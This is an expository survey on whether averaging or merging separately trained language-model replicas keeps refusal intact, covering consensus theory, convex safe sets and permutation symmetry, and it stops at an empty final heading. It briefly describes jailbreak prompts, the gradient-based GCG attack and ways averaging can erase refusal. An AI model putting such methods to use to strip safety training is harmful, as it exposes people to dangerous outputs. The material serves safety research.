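# Whether averaging separately trained model replicas preserves refusal and other safety properties

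## Replicas, averaging and refusal

Weight averaging combines several trained copies of a neural network into one network by taking the mean of their parameters. Developers of large language models use it to improve a model late in training, to merge models that have learned different skills, and to train one model across groups of computers with slow connections between them. Most finished language models have had safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. Averaging such models produces weights that none of the copies had, so the averaged model might not refuse a request that every copy would refuse. Whether refusal survives depends on where the safe models lie among all possible weight settings and on how far apart the copies have drifted.

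### Replicas and their average

A language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed sequence of mathematical operations, and weights, which are the numbers that determine what those operations compute. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to make the model better at a task, which for most of training is predicting the next piece of text. Fine-tuning trains an already capable model further on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples. A model's billion weights, for example, can be treated as the coordinates of a point θ in a billion-dimensional space, which researchers call weight space.

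Replicas are copies of a model with the same architecture that train separately for some time, on different data, in a different order or with different settings. Given replicas θ₁, …, θₙ, the averaged model is

θ̄ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1.

Each number in the averaged model is a weighted mean of the n numbers in the same position in the replicas. Setting every wᵢ to 1/n counts all replicas equally, but the weights can also differ. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six checkpoints (saved states) of a single language-model pretraining run, with larger wᵢ for the later ones.

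Averaging weights is different from averaging outputs. An ensemble runs several models on the same prompt and pools their predictions, so it needs as much compute as all its members together, while the averaged model θ̄ runs only once. A neural network is far from linear in its weights, so the output of θ̄ is generally not the mean of the replicas' outputs and can be unlike any of them.

Averaging works worst when the replicas share no training history. Hidden units in a network can be reordered without changing what the network computes, as Song and Zheng explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). The unit at position 17 in one network may therefore do the job of the unit at position 402 in another. Averaging position by position then combines units that do different jobs, and the result does neither. Experiments in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025)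 fit this explanation. Averages of separately pretrained models scored close to random guessing on downstream tests, but in continued pretraining, where the runs begin from an already trained model, averages slightly outperformed ensembles. In practice, replicas therefore start from the same weights.

### When the averaging happens

The simplest practice is to average once, after the separate runs have ended. When applied to finished fine-tuned models, this is the basic form of model merging, which combines models' weights without further training. The Allen Institute for AI averaged at an earlier stage for the 32-billion-parameter version of its open model Olmo 3. It combined two runs of mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, that had different random seeds. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the averaged model scored 2.9 and 1.6 points higher in mathematics than the two single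 runs, though initial trials on the 7-billion-parameter version showed no similar benefit. In *Trajectory Soup*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) forked several runs from one checkpoint, with changes to settings such as data order or learning rate, because extending a single run no longer brought worthwhile gains.

Periodic averaging happens during training. Each replica trains independently for a set number of steps, then a synchronisation step replaces every replica with a single model computed from all of them, and training resumes. DiLoCo, the method behind *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), generalises this by treating the replicas' mean change as a gradient, with plain averaging as a special case.

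Gossip averaging does not require all replicas to take part at once. In its simplest form, replicas exchange weights in pairs that change from round to round, and replicas i and j in a pair both become (θᵢ + θⱼ)/2. Repeated exchanges pull the replicas towards a common value, which makes gossip a kind of consensus averaging. Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026), in *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, trained language models with a variant in which each worker exchanges weights with one or two randomly drawn partners per round. Their final model is the mean of all workers' weights.

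These practices differ in how often averaging must produce a good model. A merge produces one new model, which its makers can test before release. Periodic averaging produces a new model at every synchronisation, and gossip produces a different partial average for each pair of replicas in every round. Training continues after each of these intermediate averages and may repair or worsen any damage from the averaging.

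People average models to improve quality and to make distributed training easier. A good average can outperform each of the models in it and takes no more compute to run than one of them, and a merge can add a skill to a model without new training. In distributed training, replicas that synchronise only occasionally need much less network traffic, and one slow or broken machine delays less of the work.

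### Refusal and how researchers measure it

A model refuses when it declines a request, such as one for instructions to build a weapon. Developers train this behaviour in after pretraining. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used a common recipe on models of one billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on example conversations, including safety data with refusals, and then applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt.

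The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully instead of refusing. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly but be useless, so researchers also measure benign compliance, the share of harmless requests that the model answers. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned Google's small model Gemma-3-1B-IT on a large set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get it past the refusal. The model's refusal rate on such prompts rose from 28.7% to 88.0%, but its benign compliance fell from 92.9% to 73.8%. An averaged model may also produce nothing harmful because it has lost its abilities, so Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, report a capability score next to every safety score.

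A static test uses a fixed list of harmful prompts, while an adaptive test searches for prompts that defeat a particular model. A low attack success rate on a static test does not establish that the model would resist an adaptive attack. One adaptive method, GCG, uses the model's gradients to find a string of text that breaks the refusal when added to a request. Ma and colleagues ran both kinds of test on two unmerged models that had similar attack success rates on 50 fixed requests. GCG raised the rate from 24% to 48% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 20% to 22% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

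All these numbers are noisy. Models choose their words partly at random. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models the same 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. For 18–28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once between refusal, partial answer and full answer. Another language model usually scores the responses, and it makes mistakes too. Chang and colleagues found that their judge missed many refusals of jailbreak prompts, and an audit lowered the mean non-refusal rate from 0.528 to 0.278. A gap of a few points between a replica and an averaged model can easily be noise, especially on a short list of prompts.

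### The safe set and the formal question

To pose the question exactly, one first has to fix the safety property: the prompts, the way the model samples its answers, the judge, and the threshold for passing. The safe set S is the set of all weight settings θ at which that property holds. The question is then:

If θ₁, …, θₙ all lie in S, does θ̄ = Σ wᵢθᵢ also lie in S?

"Every replica is safe" has two readings, which give different sets S. On the per-prompt reading, every replica refuses a given prompt p. Sₚ is the set of weights at which the model refuses p, for example in at least 19 of 20 sampled answers. For a list of prompts, each replica's weights must lie in Sₚ for every p on the list. On the rate reading, each replica refuses at least some fraction of the list, and different replicas can fail on different prompts.

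Suppose replicas A and B each refuse 95 of 100 prompts, with A complying on prompts 1 to 5 and B on prompts 6 to 10. Both pass a 95% threshold, but they share only 90 refusals. Even if averaging preserves every shared refusal, the averaged model could either refuse or comply on each of the other ten prompts, so its refusal rate could be anywhere from 90% to 100%. Adding replicas can reduce the number of shared refusals further. If twenty replicas each refuse 95 prompts and no two comply with the same prompt, there is no prompt that all twenty refuse.

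Real replicas that share a base model overlap far more than that. Chang and colleagues gave copies of one pretrained model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, and then sampled 20 answers from each copy to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. After correction for sampling noise, the per-prompt non-refusal rates of two such copies had an average correlation of 0.984. Even so, of the prompts that one copy failed to refuse at least 90% of the time, only 75% also reached that rate in the other copy. Some of the remaining 25% must be prompts with rates close to the 90% cutoff. For models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811 and the overlap in these prompts was 60.9%.

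The rate can also vary between replicas. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a small Llama model, fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the random seed.

An averaged model can also keep its overall score while its individual decisions change. *Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P, 2026) describes averaging pairs of replicas of a small model that answers multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points, within the margin of error, but the average differed from each of its two members on 5.2% of decisions. Although the experiment did not involve refusal, if refusals behave similarly, the refusal rate could stay the same while the averaged model answers different harmful prompts than its members did.

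### Convex and nonconvex sets

A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. A disc is convex, but the ring between two circles with the same centre is not, because a segment between opposite sides crosses the hole.

If S is convex, the average of replicas in S is always in S, for any number of replicas and any wᵢ. This is because the average can be built up two points at a time, and each step stays on a segment between points of S. If S is a ring, the result depends on the replicas. Suppose the ring is centred at the origin, with inner radius 1 and outer radius 2. The midpoint of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) is the centre of the hole, which is outside S. The midpoint of (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5) is (0.75, 0.75), which is in S because it is about 1.06 from the centre. So when S is not convex, the average may or may not be in S, but it is more likely to be if the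 replicas are close together.

The per-prompt and rate readings also differ in convexity. If every Sₚ were convex, their intersection would be too, so an average of replicas that all refuse a list of prompts would also refuse the whole list. The safe set for a 95% refusal rate on 100 prompts is instead a union of sets, one for each choice of 95 prompts, each containing the models that refuse all 95. A union of convex sets need not be convex.

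Averaging two replicas can lower the refusal rate even when every single-prompt safe set Sₚ is convex. A model's refusal margin on a prompt is how far its refusal score lies above the threshold at which it would comply. Suppose that each margin changes linearly with the weights, which makes every Sₚ convex. Out of 100 prompts, let replica A have a margin of −3 on prompts 1 to 5 and +1 on the rest, and let replica B have −3 on prompts 6 to 10 and +1 on the rest. Each replica then refuses 95 prompts. Their equal average has a margin of −1 on prompts 1 to 10, so it refuses only 90.

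### Merging methods that are and are not averages

The guarantee for convex sets covers only true averages, which several popular merging methods do not compute. Most of these methods work with task vectors. A fine-tuned model's task vector is τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, its weights θᵢ minus the weights θ₀ of the base model it started from.

| Method | What it does | True average? |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | Adds scaled task vectors to the base: θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τₙ) | Yes for λ from 0 to 1/n; in general no above that |
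| TIES | Drops the small entries of each task vector, elects a sign for each position, and averages the entries with that sign | No |
| DARE | Drops random entries of each task vector and scales up the rest to compensate | Only in expectation, and only if the scaling would give an average without the dropping |
| SLERP | Moves from one model to another along an arc instead of a straight line | No, but almost the same for models that lie close together |

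Whether task arithmetic averages the fine-tuned models depends on λ, which scales the sum of their changes from the base model. Khan and colleagues point out that λ = 1/n gives the mean of the n fine-tuned models, while λ = 1 adds the full sum of their changes. When λ is between 0 and 1/n, the result is a weighted average that includes the base model, with weight 1 − nλ. The base model then has to be safe as well, and it may not be if it has had no safety training.

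A two-dimensional example shows why TIES falls outside the definition. Let the base be (0, 0) and the fine-tuned models be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5). TIES at full scale leaves out the zeros when it averages each position, so it gives (1, 1), which is not on the segment between the two models. A convex safe set could contain both models but not (1, 1).

SLERP departs from the average much less. For two models of the same length in weight space, merged at equal weights, it gives their mean multiplied by 1/cos(Ω/2), where Ω is the angle between them. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiments, the angles were so small that the merging software treated the models as parallel and used linear averaging instead. SLERP results for models this close together are therefore evidence about true averages, while results for TIES, or for task arithmetic at λ = 1, are only indirect evidence.

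## Theory of consensus averaging under convex constraints

The theory of consensus averaging comes from work on networks of sensors, robots and processors. Each machine holds a number or a vector and repeatedly averages it with those of its neighbours until all the machines agree. Mathematicians have worked out when this succeeds, which value the machines agree on and how quickly they reach it. They have also proved that averaging cannot break a convex constraint that all the machines satisfy.

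### The averaging iteration

Suppose that each of n replicas holds a single number, and write xᵢ(t) for the number that replica i holds after t rounds. In each round, replica i takes a weighted mean of the current numbers:

xᵢ(t+1) = Wᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + Wᵢₙxₙ(t), or x(t+1) = W x(t) in matrix form.

Replica i's new number is a weighted average of the replicas' current numbers, where Wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 is the mixing weight on replica j's number and is zero if i and j do not communicate. A real model has billions of numbers, but the same W acts on each separately, so results for one number also apply to whole models.

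Dimakis, Kar and colleagues (2010), in *Gossip Algorithms for Distributed Signal Processing*, explain which conditions W must meet for the replicas to agree on their original mean. Each row must sum to 1 so that replicas that already agree do not change. Each column must also sum to 1 to preserve the mean. The new values add up to Σⱼ(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)xⱼ(t), which equals the old total for every x(t) only if every column sum Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ is 1. A nonnegative matrix with both properties is called doubly stochastic, and pairwise gossip always uses one.

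If the rows of W sum to 1 but the columns do not, the replicas can still agree, though generally not on the mean. Suppose replica 1 gives weight 1/2 to each replica, and replica 2 gives 1/4 to replica 1 and 3/4 to itself. Starting from (6, 0), the replicas move to (3, 1.5), then to (2.25, 1.875), and converge to 2, although their initial mean was 3. The weighted mean with weights 1/3 on replica 1 and 2/3 on replica 2 stays constant. These weights form the stationary distribution of W, the vector π with πW = π.

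Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025) use this effect deliberately in *Row-Stochastic Matrices Can Provably Outperform Doubly Stochastic Matrices in Decentralized Learning*. When some replicas should count for more, for instance because they have more data, they build W so that its stationary distribution equals the desired shares. They prove that, under certain conditions, this converges faster than keeping W doubly stochastic and reweighting the training losses. The choice matters less for safety than one might expect, because the guarantee for convex sets also covers weighted means.

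### Consensus distance and the speed of agreement

Kong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus Control for Decentralized Deep Learning*, measure disagreement by the consensus distance, the mean squared distance of the replicas from their average x̄:

Ξ²(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ(t) − x̄(t)‖².

Suppose four replicas are arranged in a ring, and in each round every replica's new value is half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. If one replica starts at 8 and the others at 0, the mean is 2, and the first rounds go as follows.

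| Round | Values | Ξ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (8, 0, 0, 0) | 12 |
| 1 | (4, 2, 0, 2) | 2 |
| 2 | (3, 2, 1, 2) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (2.5, 2, 1.5, 2) | 0.125 |

The starting deviations from the mean, (6, −2, −2, −2), are the sum of (4, 0, −4, 0) and (2, −2, 2, −2). Multiplying by W halves the first pattern and reduces the second to zero. Patterns that W only rescales are its eigenvectors, and the scaling factors are its eigenvalues, which for this ring are 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The eigenvalue 1 corresponds to the mean, which never changes. After round 1 only a multiple of (4, 0, −4, 0) remains, so each later round halves every deviation and reduces Ξ² to a quarter of its previous value.

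In general, the pattern that fades most slowly sets the long-run speed. *Communication-Efficient Decentralized Optimization via Double-Communication Symmetric ADMM* (2025) gives the standard result for a symmetric, doubly stochastic W on a connected network in which every node keeps some weight for itself. The eigenvalues satisfy 1 = λ₁ > λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ > −1, so the spectral gap ρ = 1 − max(|λ₂|, |λₙ|) is positive. Each round then multiplies Ξ² by at most (1 − ρ)², which is 1/4 for the ring. The most negative eigenvalue matters because replicas can overshoot. For example, two replicas that keep no weight for themselves swap values every round and never agree, because W has an eigenvalue of −1.

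Gossip with random partners follows the same rule, with the average of the possible matrices in place of W. Dimakis and colleagues show that 3 log(1/ε)/(1 − λ₂) rounds are enough to bring the relative error within ε with probability at least 1 − ε. If any two of n replicas can meet and one pair averages per round, λ₂ is 1 − 1/n, so the number of rounds grows in proportion to n. Randomly pairing all the replicas in each round is much faster. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) shows that each such round multiplies Ξ² by an expected factor of (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)). For eight replicas this is 3/7, so ten rounds without training would leave about 0.02% of the original Ξ² on average.

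When replicas train between rounds, they drift apart again and Ξ² settles at a level above zero. Kong and colleagues estimate that this level grows with the square of the learning rate and falls as mixing improves. They prove that if Ξ² stays below a critical value, training converges as fast as it would with exact averaging at every step. The proof does not require a convex loss, but it covers only how fast the gradient becomes small, which does not determine what the resulting model refuses.

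A small consensus distance means the replicas' weights are close, but the models may still behave differently. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues trained eight replicas of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model under several averaging schemes. They measured the distance between the replicas' weights and their average, and an output distance that compares the probabilities the models assign to the next token. A scheme with only pairwise averaging reached a maximum weight distance of 235 and an output distance of 0.24. A scheme that averaged all replicas in the background during training had a smaller weight distance of 145 but a larger output distance of 0.34. The two schemes ended with nearly the same perplexity (19.37 and 19.42), a measure of prediction error.

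Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues conclude that output distance tracks training performance better than weight distance does, but their results with sixteen replicas are less clear. The pairwise scheme had the smaller output distance (0.26 against 0.35) but the larger weight distance (546 against 154) and the worse perplexity (22.24 against 21.39), so perplexity tracked weight distance instead. Neither distance can replace a direct test of refusal.

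### Averaging inside one convex set

Let C be a convex set, and suppose that every replica lies in C after round t. The mixing weights in each row are nonnegative and sum to 1, so each new value xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ(t) is a weighted average of points in C. A convex set contains all weighted averages of its points, so xᵢ(t+1) is in C. By induction, every replica remains in C in all later rounds.

The proof uses only the rows of W. The columns need not sum to 1, the network need not be connected, and W can change from round to round. The result therefore covers every intermediate model gossip produces, as well as the final mean. If C is closed, meaning it includes its boundary, it also contains the limit the replicas approach.

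The proof does not cover two common features of distributed training. The first is training between rounds, which can move a replica out of C before the next average. The second is momentum in the synchronisation step, which adds part of the earlier changes to the current one. This can carry the synchronised model past the mean and out of a convex set that contains every replica. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, who used DiLoCo and variants of it, synchronised with a learning rate of 0.7 and momentum of 0.9.

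### Replicas with different constraints

The guarantee requires a single convex set that contains all the replicas, and it can fail if each replica only lies in a convex set of its own. For example, let X₁ be the half-plane of points whose first coordinate is at least 1, and X₂ the half-plane of points whose second coordinate is at least 1. Both sets are convex. Replica 1 at (1, 0) lies in X₁ and replica 2 at (0, 1) lies in X₂, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), lies in neither.

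The coordinates could represent how strongly a model refuses requests on two topics, such as weapons and fraud, with 1 as the threshold for refusal. Separate developers have taught model 1 to refuse weapons requests and model 2 to refuse fraud requests. Averaging halves the strength of each refusal, so the averaged model complies on both topics, with a refusal margin of −0.5 on each. Refusal in a real model does not depend on one weight per topic, but the example shows that the problem can arise without unusual geometry.

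Changing the mixing weights cannot make the average refuse both topics. Every weighted average of the two models has the form (s, 1 − s) with s between 0 and 1, and two numbers that sum to 1 cannot both reach the threshold of 1. Stronger refusal training can solve the problem, since models at (3, 0) and (0, 3) average to (1.5, 1.5), which refuses both topics. The required strength grows with the number of models. If each of ten models has learned to refuse a different one of ten topics and has strength 0 on the others, an equal average keeps a tenth of each refusal strength, so each model must start at ten times the threshold.

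### The projected consensus algorithm

Nedić, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2010), in *Constrained Consensus and Optimization in Multi-Agent Networks*, give an algorithm for replicas with different constraints. It relies on projection, which moves a point x to the nearest point of a set X, written P_X[x]. Each replica i starts in its own set Xᵢ. In every round it does the following:

1. It receives the current values xⱼ(t) from its neighbours.
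2. It averages them with its own value: wᵢ(t) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(t)xⱼ(t).
3. It projects the result onto its own set: xᵢ(t+1) = P_Xᵢ[wᵢ(t)].

No replica needs a description of any other replica's constraint. Information about the other constraints arrives only through the averages.

The convergence proof assumes that each Xᵢ is closed and convex, and that the sets share at least one point. The mixing weights must be doubly stochastic, and each replica must give at least a fixed positive weight to itself and to every neighbour it receives information from. The network may change over time, but information must keep flowing from every replica to every other, with a fixed upper limit on the time between exchanges.

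Under these assumptions, Nedić and colleagues prove that all replicas converge to the same point in X, the intersection of all the sets, so that point satisfies every constraint. If the sets have no common point, the replicas cannot converge to a common point, and their values may oscillate or grow without limit.

Nedić and colleagues prove a rate only for a special case, in which all n replicas communicate in every round with equal weights 1/n and X contains a ball of some radius δ > 0 around a point c. Then, with x* as the common limit,

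Σᵢ ‖xᵢ(t) − x*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/(4R²))ᵗ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ(0) − x*‖², where R = (1/δ) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ(0) − c‖.

The squared error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. The guaranteed rate is slow when the replicas start far from the common region or when that region is narrow.

The two-constraint example meets all these conditions. Projecting onto X₁ raises the first coordinate to 1 if it is lower and leaves the second alone, and projecting onto X₂ does the reverse. With equal weights, the algorithm gives:

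| Round | Replica 1 | Replica 2 | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| 2 | (1, 0.75) | (0.75, 1) | (0.875, 0.875) |
| 3 | (1, 0.875) | (0.875, 1) | (0.9375, 0.9375) |

Both replicas converge to (1, 1), where both constraints hold. The sum of squared distances from that point falls from 2 to 0.5 to 0.125, a drop of 75% per round. The drop guaranteed by the general bound is much smaller. In this example R² is above 8 for any choice of ball, so the guaranteed drop is less than 1/32, or about 3%, per round.

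In this run, the average satisfies neither constraint after any finite number of rounds, because projection brings a replica only to the edge of its set. In the language-model reading, an average released when the algorithm stopped would still comply on both topics, though only just. Stricter thresholds solve this. If the replicas project onto coordinates of at least 1.1 instead of 1, their average reaches (1.025, 1.025) after three rounds and refuses both topics by the original standard.

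### Where the proof uses convexity

The proof tracks the sum of squared distances from the replicas to a point y that satisfies all the constraints. Averaging cannot increase this sum, because squared distance is convex in any Euclidean space and the columns of W sum to 1. This step does not depend on the shape of the constraint sets.

The projection step does. For a closed convex set Xᵢ and any y in it,

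‖P_Xᵢ[w] − y‖² ≤ ‖w − y‖² − ‖P_Xᵢ[w] − w‖².

Projection therefore brings a replica closer to every acceptable point, by an amount that depends on how far the replica moves. In the example, w = (0.5, 0.5) has a squared distance of 0.5 from (1, 1). Projection onto X₁ moves it a squared distance of 0.25 to (1, 0.5), which is a squared distance of 0.25 from (1, 1). The inequality can fail for a set that is not convex. In the ring with inner radius 1 and outer radius 2, projecting (0.5, 0) gives (1, 0), which is farther from the acceptable point (−1, 0) than (0.5, 0) was.

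By this inequality, each projection reduces a finite total of squared distance, so the projection moves must shrink to zero. The iteration is then almost plain averaging, which brings the replicas together. Since each replica stays in its own closed set, any point they approach together lies in all the sets. Their total distance from that point never increases, so they converge to it. The proof of the rate also uses convexity, which guarantees that an average slightly outside X can be made to satisfy every constraint by moving it a short distance towards the centre of the ball inside X.

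### Extensions of the algorithm

Later work weakened several assumptions but kept convexity. Nedić and Liu (2014), in *Lyapunov Approach to Consensus Problems*, prove convergence without requiring the columns of W to sum to 1, though some conditions on the weights and the network remain. Their rate result also covers networks in which not all replicas communicate directly. It requires that a point close to every individual set also be close to the intersection, which is true for half-spaces. In the two-constraint example, the distance to the intersection is at most √2 times the larger of the distances to X₁ and X₂. Nedić and Liu cannot specify which point of the intersection the replicas reach, so the algorithm guarantees an acceptable model but not the one closest to the original average.

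*An Approximate Projected Consensus Algorithm for Computing Intersection of Convex Sets* (Lou, Shi and colleagues, 2012) studies inexact projection, because exact projection is often impractical. Each replica moves only a fraction of the way to its set, in a direction that may be wrong by some angle. The replicas still reach a common acceptable point if these fractions add up to infinity over time and the angle errors, multiplied by the fractions, have a finite sum, so the errors must fade. Lou and colleagues also identify 45 degrees as the critical angle for keeping the replicas' values bounded.

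Nedić and colleagues also analyse training, in which each replica, after averaging, takes a step to lower its own loss and then projects the result onto its constraint set. If all replicas share one closed convex set, the losses are convex with bounded slopes, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate such as 1/t, all replicas converge to the same best acceptable point. When the constraint sets differ, the proof covers only fully connected networks with constant, equal averaging weights.

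### Consequences for language models

Some of these results apply unchanged to language models. The iteration x(t+1) = W x(t) is linear in the weights regardless of what the model computes from them, so gossip without further training brings language-model replicas to their mean, just as it does temperature readings. If the mean is unsafe, every replica converges to an unsafe model.

Averaging also preserves convex constraints on the weights. If every replica stays within a distance r of the base model, so does the average, and if every replica leaves a layer unchanged from the base model, the average does too. These constraints limit how far the average can move, but they do not guarantee refusal, because the other layers can change what reaches the frozen one.

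Refusal is a constraint on a model's outputs, and none of the theorems shows that the weights satisfying it form a convex set. *Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs in Decentralized Optimization* (Nedić, Olshevsky and Rabbat, 2017) surveys only convex objectives, including those of linear regression, logistic regression and support vector machines, whereas neural network objectives are generally not convex. Reordering a safe network's hidden units leaves it equally safe, but averaging the original weights with the reordered ones may produce an unsafe network.

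Projected consensus also requires a procedure that finds the nearest weights at which a language model refuses a given list of requests, and nobody has one. Safety fine-tuning after a merge resembles a projection, but Lou and colleagues' result requires a bound on the error of the projection's direction, and fine-tuning comes with no such bound. The constraints may also have no common solution. If one developer requires refusal of all questions about drug doses and another requires helpful answers to them, no model satisfies both.

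The invariance result still applies to a nonconvex safe set if some convex part of the set contains all the replicas. For example, if every model within a distance r of replica 1 is safe and the other replicas all lie within that distance, then every weighted average of the replicas is safe. For language models, it is hard to show that such a region exists and is large enough to contain replicas that were trained separately.

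## Theory for nonconvex constraints and neural networks

If a constraint is nonconvex, the average of several replicas can violate it even when every replica satisfies it and they all behave identically. Some guarantees still hold if the replicas' weights are close enough together. The more sharply the model's behaviour changes with its weights, the closer they must be.

### Points on a circle

The points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) lie on the unit circle, but their mean, the centre, does not. Engineers meet this problem when machines must converge on a common direction or orientation. Directions form a sphere and orientations a curved set of matrices. Consensus algorithms for such smooth curved sets, called manifolds, replace the ordinary mean in one of two ways.

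The first option is to average as usual and then move to the nearest point of the manifold. *A Decentralized Proximal Gradient Tracking Algorithm for Composite Optimization on Riemannian Manifolds* (Wang, Bao and Liu, 2024) calls this point the induced arithmetic mean. It is not unique for opposite points on a circle, because their average is the centre, which is equally far from every point of the circle. For points that are close together, the correction is small. Two points on the unit circle at angles φ and −φ from (1, 0) have the mean (cos φ, 0), which is 1 − cos φ away from the circle. This distance is 0.015 for φ = 10° and 0.5 for φ = 60°.

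The gap is exactly half the mean squared distance of the two points from their induced mean, (1, 0). Wang, Bao and Liu use a general bound of this kind. For points close enough together on a compact smooth manifold, the gap is at most a constant times their mean squared distance from the induced mean. Halving these distances therefore cuts the bound to a quarter. Wang, Bao and Liu's training algorithm makes the correction in every round, much as projected consensus does for convex sets.

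The second way stays on the manifold throughout. In the algorithm from *Riemannian Consensus for Manifolds with Bounded Curvature* (Tron, Afsari and Vidal, 2012), each replica moves towards its neighbours along geodesics, the shortest paths within the manifold. The counterpart of the ordinary mean is the Fréchet mean, the point with the smallest sum of squared geodesic distances to the replicas. The opposite points on the circle have two Fréchet means, (0, 1) and (0, −1). The Fréchet mean is unique if all the replicas lie in a small enough ball, which on a sphere means within less than 90 degrees of some centre. Tron and colleagues show that even then the replicas can converge to a different point.

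Like projected consensus, both methods require computations that nobody can carry out on the set of models that refuse. But in one respect, refusal is easier to preserve under averaging than membership of a circle. A circle has no thickness, so the mean of any two different points on it lies off the circle. By contrast, if a model's refusal margin is clearly positive and changes continuously with the weights, all models close enough to it also refuse.

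### Two networks with swapped hidden units

A further problem is that two neural networks can behave identically and still be far apart in weight space. For example, a tiny network could take two inputs, the evidence h that a prompt is harmful and the evidence b that it is benign. It computes the refusal score relu(h) − relu(b), where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and refuses if the score is above 1. One hidden unit handles h and the other handles b. Two such networks, A and B, differ only in the order of these units.

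| Network | Input to unit 1 | Output weight of unit 1 | Input to unit 2 | Output weight of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | h | 1 | b | −1 |
| B | b | −1 | h | 1 |
| Average | (h + b)/2 | 0 | (h + b)/2 | 0 |

A and B give the same score on every input. Their average has output weights of 0, so it scores 0 on every input and never refuses. On a prompt with h = 2 and b = 0, A and B both have a refusal margin of 1, while the average has a margin of −1.

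Unequal averages weaken refusal less. If B has weight λ and A has weight 1 − λ, the score for nonnegative h and b is (1 − 2λ)²(h − b). At λ = 0.1, the same prompt scores 1.28, so the model still refuses. It complies when λ is between about 0.15 and 0.85.

The same reordering is possible in any layer of interchangeable units. For a layer with weights W and biases c, followed by a layer with weights V, replacing W with PW, c with Pc and V with VPᵀ leaves the network's function unchanged for any permutation matrix P. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ such reorderings for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

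This symmetry nearly rules out a convex safe set. Every reordering of a safe model is also safe, so a convex safe set would have to contain the average over all reorderings. In that average, all units in a reordered layer have the same weights, so the layer does no more than a single unit could. Such a network might still refuse everything, but it is very unlikely to have the safety property if that property also requires helpful answers to harmless requests.

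### Shared training and linear mode connectivity

The swapped-unit failure is rare among models fine-tuned from the same base, because units in the same position already have the same function. The main evidence comes from studies that measure the loss along the straight line between two trained models' weights. Two models have linear mode connectivity if the loss does not rise markedly anywhere on that line.

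Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They made two copies of an image classifier, trained them with different data orders and random image changes, and measured the error of 30 models along the line between the two trained copies. The barrier is the highest error on the line minus the mean error of the two ends. They counted two models as connected if the barrier was below 2 percentage points.

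When the copies separated at random initialisation, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest. This error barrier disappeared when the copies separated later: after 1.5% of training for VGG-16 and 3% for ResNet-20, both small image networks, and after 16% for Inception-v3 and 20% for ResNet-50, two larger networks trained on ImageNet.

Copies that separate late also have less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result. To test this, Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, giving each copy a full-length training run after the split. The barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones, so the shared early training explains the result.

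*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to understand this. Nothing in a symmetric layer favours one unit over another for a given feature, so the random initialisation determines which unit learns it. The results of Frankle and colleagues suggest that randomness in early training can still change the outcome. Fine-tuning starts much later, after pretraining has established what each unit does, and normally changes this only a little. In the toy example, two fine-tuned versions of network A would both keep the h-unit in the first position.

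Performance can change smoothly along the line between two related models' weights. In *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) averaged the weights of two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained to answer directly and one trained to reason at length first. The two versions' weights have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer. The mean score across five mathematics benchmarks was 78.4% for the direct version, 88.2% for the reasoning version, 85.3% for an equal average of the two, and 89.9% for a mix of 70% reasoning version and 30% direct version.

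The share of answers given in the reasoning mode changed much more abruptly, from 0% with 30% of the weight on the reasoning version to 64% at equal weights and 100% with 70%. Accuracy can therefore change smoothly along the line between two models while a behaviour switches suddenly. Refusal might switch in the same way, since it is also a choice between two kinds of answer. But the two original models already differed in how often they used the reasoning mode, so the result does not show that averaging can destroy a behaviour they share.

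### Aligning separately trained networks

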